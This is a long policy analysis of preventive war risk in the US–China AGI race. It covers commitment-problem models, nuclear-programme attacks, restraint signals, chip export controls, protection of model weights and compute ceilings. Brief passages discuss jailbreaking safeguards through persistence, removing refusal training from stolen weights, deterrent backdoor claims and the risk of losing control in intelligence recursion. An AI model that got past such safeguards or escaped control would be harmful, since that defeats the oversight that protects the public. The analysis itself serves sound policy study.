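| Situation | w | v | Later periods needed before war pays |
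|---|---|---|---|
| The shift is certain | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| The shift has a 50% chance of happening | 0.4 | 0.25 | 5 |
| The shift has a 10% chance of happening | 0.4 | 0.45 | War never pays |
| War costs 0.3 per period instead of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| War costs as much as the state could hope to win | 0 | 0 | War never pays |

The calculation gives future periods the same weight as the present one and assumes that a war prevents the shift permanently. If an attack only delayed the shift by one period, attacking would be worth 0.8 no matter how many periods followed, and the declining state would do better to accept the offer.

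In this theory, the declining state attacks, because a rising one gains by waiting. But Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War, as Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War*. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, months after Washington had cut off its oil. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan as a case of strategic desperation and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. American export controls on chips hold back a rival's growth, as the oil embargo did, but they are much less severe. Japan's navy would have run out of fuel, whereas China can still make its own chips and run its economy without the best American ones.

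### Does the theory fit AI?

Delaney thinks AI makes the commitment problem unusually severe. States normally keep their agreements partly because others will punish violations by withdrawing trade or military cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from such punishment. Delaney adds that if a state with superintelligence could guarantee that it would leave other countries alone and share the wealth, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

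He estimates that a country that alone had superintelligence would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent, because almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably overcome a nuclear deterrent. In the table above, war becomes worthwhile after five periods under the first estimate and never does under the second. Another reader expected rivals to see superintelligence mainly as a harmless commercial product, whose military uses would grow too gradually to cause alarm.

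Fearon returned to the subject thirty years after his original paper, in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues for Perry World House and RAND, and largely agreed with the first reader. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade and have let it resist American pressure to give them up.

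Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken a particular nuclear force, but he expects the country that owns it to respond. That country could keep missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies, or smuggle small warheads into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. Any computer would also face some limits. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between lines of attack, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out.

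He also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He says someone who believed that should want to destroy all such research everywhere, including their own country's, and would have no good reason to race, since nobody could trust any government with such an AI.

In the formula, nuclear weapons raise v, because they let a state that falls behind in AI protect what it cares about most. If they guarantee it 0.2 of each later prize, war is worthwhile only after four later periods instead of two, and if they guarantee it 0.4, war is never worthwhile. But the guarantee covers only vital interests. Fearon accepts that AI might help a state take territory that matters less to its opponent. A country without nuclear weapons lacks this protection entirely. Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous, because a government that discovered foreign warheads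 hidden in its cities might go to war over them.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side wants to strike first because it fears the other is about to attack.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider war unlikely. Their study for RAND identifies four things on which a preventive attack depends, according to a summary in the newsletter Import AI:

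- How large, fast and lasting a shift in power leaders expect. The danger is greatest if they think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages that latecomers cannot match.
- Whether an attack would prevent the shift.
- What the attack would cost.
- Whether leaders believe that conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

All four have to point towards war. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all four would do so would be about 6 percent. But they are unlikely to be independent, since a government that expects a rival to become overwhelmingly powerful will probably also expect that rival to use its power.

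Leaders may not meet the first condition. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But if an intelligence explosion were visible, they think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. Import AI observes that an official who comes to believe AGI will transform the world also has more reason to consider an attack. This creates a dilemma for people who want to warn governments about AI.

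China might have good reasons to wait even if its leaders took AGI seriously. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies pay for the pioneering research, steal the results and try to put them to better use. An attack on American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy. This strategy depends on the gap staying small enough for China to close, as it was for most of 2026.

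Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which would make the laggard the target. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might expect it to make an attack more effective and retaliation weaker, whereas a laggard would have to act on a forecast. Still, some Americans already discuss attacking if the United States falls behind. In his CNAS paper, Jacob Stokes writes that if China made a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider strikes on the datacentres that produced it, possibly before China had finished its AGI.

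### What states did about nuclear programmes

Several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival that was about to acquire nuclear weapons. The table lists the best-known cases.

| Programme | What its opponents did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | The United States did not attack | First test in August 1949 |
| China, 1963–1964 | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | First test in October 1964 |
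| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq started a larger secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, until 2010 | The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges | Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Estimates of the delay ranged from months to about two years |

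The closest historical parallel to an AGI monopoly is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some American officers and politicians wanted to use them before the Soviet Union caught up, but President Truman's government rejected the idea. NSC-68, its secret strategy review of 1950, judged that an atomic attack would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The government had also expected the monopoly to last longer. In 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first bomb in 1953.

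This counts somewhat against the expectation that a leader would fight to keep its monopoly. But during its monopoly, the United States had only a small number of bombs, which could not win a war by themselves. Truman might have faced a harder choice with a weapon that could disarm the Soviet Union without a long war.

Washington worried about China more than China's strength at the time might suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask Nikita Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would help stop the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The following year, a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, and that bombing would delay it by only a few years. President Johnson's advisers, who expected a small shift and a short delay in the formula's terms, decided against an unprovoked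 attack in September 1964.

All the attacks in the table were on countries without nuclear weapons. Iraq was busy fighting Iran in 1981 and could do little to Israel. Syria did not retaliate in 2007, and Israel's public silence made it easier for Syria's president to ignore the raid without humiliation. Iran retaliated in 2025 by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days.

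*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and compares these with pairs of countries in which neither happened. They found that such plans were more common than people had assumed. Three things that make a future bomb look more threatening also made states more likely to attack or consider attacking: having fought the other country before, a highly autocratic government in that country, and very different foreign policy interests between the two.

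By this measure, the United States and China have reason to fear each other. They fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and their interests differ widely. The finding about autocracy would make an American attack on China more likely than the reverse. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied programmes in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so their results are weak evidence about attacks on a nuclear power.

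### Did the attacks work?

Israel's preventive attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor closed one route to a bomb but probably hastened progress along another. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq's work on nuclear weapons was unfocused before the raid and that the French-built reactor, which Israel destroyed, was poorly suited to making plutonium under inspection. After the raid, Saddam Hussein launched a determined secret effort to enrich uranium, with far more staff and money. Osirak used to be the standard example of a successful preventive attack because Iraq never got a bomb, but the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed stopped the enrichment effort.

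The opposite happened in Syria. The government had depended on North Korean help for a single reactor, had no obvious substitute for it, and was fighting a civil war within four years.

Stuxnet probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. It caused confusion for months, but Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The 2025 bombing did much more physical damage. In an early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years. Iran then stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where it kept about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war.

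An attack seems to delay the target's programme longest when the target has one vulnerable facility and cannot replace it. An attack can also make the target more determined and harder to watch, so the attacker knows less about the programme than before. A government that attacks may have to do so again every few years.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

| Feature of the nuclear cases | Does it apply to the United States and China? |
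|---|---|
| The target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons | No |
| One or two sites were essential | Less so, because leading developers use many datacentres |
| The target relied on foreign suppliers | Yes, especially for advanced chips |
| The target's knowledge survived the attack | Yes, and it can also copy its model weights |
| The target could turn to a secret programme | Yes, though a large one would be hard to hide |
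| A treaty limited what the target could build | No |

The first row matters most. Nobody has bombed a nuclear-armed state to keep it from acquiring a new technology. The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites during their 1969 border conflict, when China had only a handful of nuclear weapons, but did not attack. In a war between today's nuclear powers, either side could easily lose more than it could hope to win, as in the last row of the earlier table.

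The comparison with nuclear programmes holds better for covert attacks. Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges without leading to a war, and a similar attack on a datacentre might not lead to one either. But the developer could probably repair the damage, as Iran did.

Because China depends on foreign suppliers for chips and chip-making machines, the United States can slow China's AI by restricting exports, an option Israel did not have against Iraq. The United States would lose much less by doing this than by attacking, so it has less need to attack. But the restrictions also give China a stronger motive to attack, because they make it more likely that China will fall behind.

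In March 2026, during a war that had already begun, Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes were not an attempt to stop anyone from developing AGI. A war over Taiwan and its chip factories could similarly lead to attacks on AI facilities, even if neither side had planned a preventive attack.

### Can a leader promise not to exploit its lead?

If the commitment problem causes preventive wars, a believable promise could prevent them. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest, examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. Unlike a pause or a deliberate balance of capabilities, this strategy would let the United States keep its lead.

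Patell and Guest model the problem as a game between a leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The game has three steps:

1. The leader chooses whether to send a signal of restraint, and how costly to make it.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

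Suppose each side loses 20 in a war. If the leader exploits its advantage, the rival loses 100. An aggressive leader gains 50 from doing so, and a restrained one gains nothing. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20/100, or 20 percent.

A leader cannot reassure its rival with a speech, because an aggressive leader would give the same speech. A sacrifice, such as scrapping some weapons, does not work either. To avoid a war, a restrained leader would give up as much as 20, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 70, because peace saves it 20 and lets it gain 50 later. The aggressive leader will therefore copy any sacrifice that a restrained one would make, and the rival learns nothing. Threats are different, because a state can show that it is serious by making a sacrifice that a bluffing state would not make.

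A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is 60, even an aggressive leader would end up 10 worse off by exploiting its advantage, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces. If the penalty is only 40, an aggressive leader makes the promise, waits until it is strong enough, and then breaks it for a net gain of 10.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Does it restrain an aggressive leader? |
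|---|---|---|
| Scrapping weapons | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Maintaining a costly programme of reassurance | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Staking its reputation on a public promise | Only if it breaks the promise | Only if the damage exceeds its gain |
| Depositing assets with a third party | Now, with repayment if it keeps the promise | Only if the deposit exceeds its gain |

In one case, the promise would also reveal the leader's intentions. An aggressive leader might fear losing an unused advantage as its rival caught up. If it feared this more than an immediate war, and the penalty for exploitation were at least 70, it would rather fight than make the promise, so its refusal would show that it was aggressive.

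A penalty for breaking a promise must still hurt a state that has become far more powerful, which is difficult to ensure. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other countries might be unable to punish the United States. A deposit that looks enormous today could seem trivial once AI had multiplied a country's economy.

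*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests depositing computing power instead of money. The United States could place a large number of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would grow in value along with AI, and the United States could leave it there indefinitely. But both sides would have to trust the host, and the host would need to act before American forces reached the chips. Patell and Guest accept that no American government would currently agree to anything like this.

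The leader could also try to make itself unable to exploit its lead. It might train its AI systems to refuse to help with attacks on another country's sovereignty, or build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself if it enters certain airspace. Rivals would have to be sure that these limits worked, that nobody could remove them, and that the leader had no other AI systems or weapons without them. Users can still get current models to do things their developers have forbidden, and an AI that refused to help with such attacks might still help design a successor that would.

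### When would a rival believe it?

Most of these obstacles concern a rival that is sure it faces a decisive and hostile American advantage. A real government would be uncertain whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether Washington would use it to destroy other states. Suppose China puts these chances at 70, 80 and 50 percent. The chance that all three are true is then 28 percent, above the 20 percent threshold at which China should attack. If American reassurances lowered the last figure from 50 to 35 percent, the combined chance would fall to just under 20 percent and China would do better to wait.

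In that situation, several modest measures might be enough. Congress could require its consent before a first strike and demand earlier reports on covert operations. The government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and developers could write that principle into the documents that set out how their models should behave. None of these would bind a determined president, but each would make exploitation a little harder or more embarrassing. They could also backfire, because new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were close.

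How much China would lose in a war matters as much as the promise of restraint. If it would lose 80 in a preventive war instead of 20, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of being exploited is above 80 percent. Nuclear weapons therefore make a promise of restraint easier to accept, because the promise doesn't have to reduce China's fear of exploitation as much.

A sincere promise can still fail if the government changes. Suppose China is certain of the American advantage and trusts the current president, but the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive successor. With the original cost of 20, China should wait only while the chance of such a successor is below 20 percent. If an aggressive government has a 5 percent chance of taking over each year, the risk reaches about 19 percent after four years and 23 percent after five. China could therefore wait if it expected to catch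 up within four years. If it expected the gap to widen, it would need a guarantee that outlasted several presidents.

The promise would also have to cover private companies. Google DeepMind built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power. A pledge that bound the Pentagon but not private developers would probably do little to reassure Beijing.

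## Can the frontier be kept to a few developers and below a dangerous level?

Two governments can manage threats and promises more easily than five. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence with nonproliferation, which would keep most actors from obtaining dangerous AI. Some of their critics would also cap what the great powers can build. Both policies become harder to enforce as developers need less compute to reach a given capability.

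### Why numbers matter

If each power has an independent 2 percent chance of attempting a breakout in any year, two powers have a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) of going ten years without an attempt, and five have a 36 percent chance (0.98^50). Five powers would be as safe as two only if each cut its yearly chance to 0.8 percent.

But each additional power also watches the others and may stop their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can expect to lose its project if even one rival finds the risk unacceptable. If each rival has an independent 40 percent chance of stopping an attempt, a power succeeds 60 percent of the time against one rival but only 13 percent of the time against four.

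| Chance over ten years | Two powers | Five powers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a breakout | 67% | 36% |
| No attempt succeeds, if each rival has a 40% chance of stopping it | 79% | 88% |
| No attempt succeeds, if each rival has a 10% chance of stopping it | 70% | 52% |

Five powers prevent domination better than two if each rival's chance of stopping an attempt is above about 26 percent. The chance might be lower than that if governments leave sabotage to one another. Russia, for example, might prefer to let China attack an American project and suffer the retaliation. Rivals that rely on similar satellites may also all miss the same project. Even if sabotage usually works, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years is 64 percent with five powers, compared with 33 percent with two, and any attempt could start a war.

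Extra watchers help less once several powers are running risky projects at the same time, a situation Hendrycks and colleagues call "global Russian roulette". If each power starts an intelligence recursion with a 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 percent with two powers and 41 percent with five. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer a limit close to three in a million, the highest risk the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test, when scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

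Competition can also make each developer more careless. In the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 minus the team's safety level.

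Suppose every team considers losing as bad as a disaster and knows the others' capabilities. The leader can then take only as much precaution as its lead over the runner-up allows, because otherwise the runner-up could drop its own precautions and win. The lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. If μ is 1, the chance of a disaster is n/(n + 1), which is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. If μ is 4, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, the chance is 23 percent for two teams and 45 percent for five.

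If teams know only their own capability and μ is very large, however, extra teams reduce the danger, because the best of many teams is likely to be so capable that it can be careful and still win. When μ is 10, the chance of a disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. The model leaves out sabotage and agreements, and it draws every team's capability from the same range. A real newcomer with few chips would put much less pressure on the leader than the model assumes.

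A government may not know how many rivals it has. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026) studies an agent that has found another and must decide whether to strike it, work with it or do neither, without knowing who else is nearby. In one example, where the other agent is a known aggressor, striking is the better choice whatever unseen agents might do only if the chance that one of them acts is below about 45 percent. Over a much longer period, that limit falls to 4 percent. Real states know more about third parties than Dam's agents do, but a state that attacked its main rival could still misjudge how the others would respond.

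### Three ways to stop AI from spreading

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three levers, aimed mainly at terrorists and small hostile states.

| Lever | What it involves | Main gaps in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Licensing and tracking advanced chips | Smuggling, and chips that companies rent abroad |
| Information security | Protecting model weights and research ideas | Theft, and models whose developers publish the weights |
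| AI security | Safeguards that block dangerous requests | Persistent users, and models outside their developers' control |

They start with chips because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and because compute is a good guide to capability. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. Under their plan, sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were still in place and that owners had scrapped any they declared obsolete. New software could also make a chip stop working in the wrong country, or let it connect only to approved chips.

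### Smuggled and rented chips

Current controls fall well short of this. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The Singapore company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. In an audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the United States allowed their sale in December 2025.

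Trade records suggest that chips are also being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. *Covert Compute*, Kondi's 2026 C4ADS report on diverted chips, also identifies university purchases as a likely route into China.

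Some warning signs should be easy to check. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of datacentre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An official who asked where the company planned to run them might have stopped the shipments.

Chinese companies often had no need to smuggle restricted chips, because they could generally rent them abroad legally. A new American rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to stop these rentals. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls says the rule brings remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips (BIS 2026).

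According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a datacentre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies to datacentres anywhere in the world and also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Datacentres that already provide this much compute to them have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although many American companies there are exempt.

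The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Companies cannot avoid it by splitting one large job among several datacentres, because the rule combines the totals of sites that operate as a single network. But many small, separate sites could still run finished models for Chinese customers without reaching the threshold.

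### Copied models and published weights

A state or terrorist group that cannot get enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to steal one. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak them for ideological reasons. Developers would give fewer people access, and governments would help vet staff and warn companies about new hacking methods. A developer could also claim, truthfully or not, that it had hidden a back door in its weights, to make thieves afraid to use them.

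A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Limits on each account do little to prevent this. If each account were limited to 1,000 questions a day, a company with 10,000 accounts could still collect 10 million answers daily. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Ahmed lists the resulting crackdown among the pressures that could leave Chinese models further behind.

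Distillation has mixed effects on a multipolar balance. It spreads dangerous abilities, but it also helps the second power stay close to the leader. If the crackdown on distillation works, fewer developers will be near the frontier, and China will have more reason to fear American dominance.

Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities most widely, and nobody can undo it. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Chip controls strict enough to stop terrorists from training such a model might therefore not stop them from using one.

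Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any AI that matches an expert virologist. They consider such a release potentially far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. The great powers share an interest in a ban, but their companies also want to attract users. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's own chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

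The time available for a ban depends on the gap between the best model and the best open one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese developer published a model as soon as it caught up, anyone could download a model with a dangerous ability within about a year of that ability first appearing in the United States, even with an American ban in place.

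The United States has no special export control on weights either. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the control. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule formally removed it.

### Safeguards against misuse

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters to check questions and answers. "Circuit breakers" interrupt a model when its internal activity suggests it is working on a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues mention systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past their safeguards. They also suggest developers check the identity of customers who want access to sensitive abilities.

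These safeguards help against casual misuse, but a patient attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 20,000 succeeds, a group that tries 20,000 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The developer can lower that chance by banning suspicious accounts. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so even a leading developer did not consider its existing filters good enough.

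Safeguards also depend on the other two levers, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's refusal training and run it without filters. Barnett and Scher doubt that society can rely on better defences instead, because biological weapons in particular appear to favour the attacker.

### Limiting a great power

The United States and China both gain if terrorists cannot get dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this shared interest to the one behind American help in securing Russia's nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. They hope China will guard its chips closely if the United States does the same.

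American export controls make that harder, because they also aim to deny China the best chips. If Grunewald's estimate is right, an honest Chinese register would expose the source of almost half the country's AI compute and so help the United States enforce those controls. China would have much more reason to cooperate if the United States allowed it to own a certain number of chips legally.

Controls on China do limit the frontier. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier estimates that a Huawei datacentre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China would fall further behind if it lost access to foreign chips before it could replace them.

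*The Closing Window* estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If China lost half of its compute, it would have to double its efficiency to train the same model. By a rough calculation, that would take about eight months at the slowest rate and two months at the fastest. The real delay would probably be longer, because China would also have fewer chips for experiments and for running AI systems that do research.

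Even a delay of this size could matter to a government that fears a decisive American lead. In the earlier example, a rival should attack if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the leader will exploit its advantage. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the United States would exploit a decisive lead. If controls raised the chance of such a lead from 20 to 50 percent, the chance of exploitation would rise from 10 to 25 percent, past that threshold. As before, the danger of nuclear war would raise the threshold.

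The November rule may also make chips harder to track. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, because rented chips stay in large datacentres where inspectors can find them. The rule restricts renting for Chinese customers. Some may buy smuggled chips instead, and China now has a stronger reason to build a supply chain that other countries cannot monitor.

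Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects a policy somewhere in between. Such a policy could annoy Beijing without holding it back much, although leaky controls would at least make a decisive American lead less likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose trying to keep model weights from a superpower such as China, partly because they think doing so would drive away talent that American companies need. They say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies, that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance, and that the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

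Leaving the weights within China's reach makes sense if the aim is a balance between two powers. But it weakens nonproliferation, because a model that China steals can spread further. A Chinese company might publish a version of it, or criminals might steal it from a less secure server. The United States would then depend on Chinese security to keep American models away from terrorists.

### A ceiling on capability

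Limiting the number of developers does not stop the remaining ones from building something dangerous. Abecassis of MIRI therefore proposes red lines on chip-making or concentrated compute to prevent all advanced AI development. An earlier limit gives rivals more time to respond to a breach.

| What the limit covers | What a rival would look for | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Factories and specialised machines | Years |
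| Concentrating compute | Large datacentres | Months to years |
| Large training runs | How a datacentre uses its chips | Months |
| Fully automated research | The work of AI systems inside a company | Weeks to months |
| Using a dangerous model | A few chips anywhere | Little or none |

An early limit restricts harmless work too. A hospital's AI and a weapons designer's AI may use the same chips, so limiting chip production makes computing more expensive for both. Governments would have to give up some of the benefits of AI before anyone could show that the next model was dangerous, which may be hard to explain to voters.

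The plan in *The Closing Window* tries to reduce this drawback. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move large groups of chips into monitored datacentres. They would also track new chips and restrict research that makes the limit less effective. People could still use existing models, and developers could still train small or specialised ones. The plan would work only if rivals trusted the monitoring, which relies on the verification methods described earlier. Without that trust, they might have to switch off or disconnect their chips, and would lose the use of existing models as well.

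Barnett prefers to stop dangerous models before they are trained because governments may be unable to get rid of them afterwards. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. So a state that destroyed its only dangerous model could not convince a suspicious rival that it had.

### What one company's restraint achieves

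Anthropic tried a much weaker form of restraint. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its developers' intentions. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

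Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. He hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions to attract staff and customers, and he wants laws that apply to all of them.

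The six-week delay will probably have little direct effect. Using a model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start its next training run with better methods.

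Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If Anthropic kept this up while research was being automated, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waiting periods have a larger effect than a single delay because they slow every generation of models. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

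These estimates are very uncertain, and they concern the pace of a leading developer. A company that slows down delays the frontier only until the next company overtakes it. If Anthropic is two weeks ahead of OpenAI, a six-week delay by Anthropic postpones the next advance by two weeks at most. A law could bind every American company, but it would delay the frontier only until another country overtook them. Five months is close to the lower end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slower development, which the United States cannot get from its lead alone.

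Using up the lead would also give China less reason to fear American dominance, but two equal rivals may race harder than a leader and a distant follower. A company's delay is still useful as practice, and it gives other governments some evidence that a leading developer will give something up for safety, although six weeks is not much to give up.

### How long could a ceiling last?

A limit on compute weakens as methods improve, because developers can train a dangerous model with fewer chips. Suppose the limit is M times lower than the compute that such a model needs today, and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The limit then lasts for

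ln M / ln g years.

The table uses the highest and lowest estimates of progress from *The Closing Window*, and an invented rate of 1.5 for a world that strictly limits AI research.

| How far the limit is below today's requirement | Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100 times | 11 years | 4.2 years | 13 months |
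| 1,000 times | 17 years | 6.3 years | 20 months |

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more computers under inspection. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today. At the slower of the two estimated rates, it would take 10,000 after about two years, and satellites can still reliably detect a site of that size. After another two years it would take 1,000, and a site that small can look like a hospital or a supermarket from the outside. Developers might also learn to spread training over many small sites, or to make a permitted model dangerous by letting it work longer on each problem.

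The table shows how much depends on slowing research. Barnett thinks a halt that lasts more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, since few people can advance the frontier and a government would struggle to recruit the best of them in secret. But many useful ideas need only a handful of chips, and researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate.

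Governments can repair some failures more easily than others. *The Closing Window* sorts them into three groups:

| Can governments reverse it? | Examples |
|---|---|
| Yes | States refuse inspections, nobody enforces the rules, or AI companies gain too much political influence |
| With difficulty | Untracked chips spread, training over many small sites becomes practical, or society comes to depend on AI |
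| Almost impossible | Better algorithms become known, or a developer trains or releases a dangerous model |

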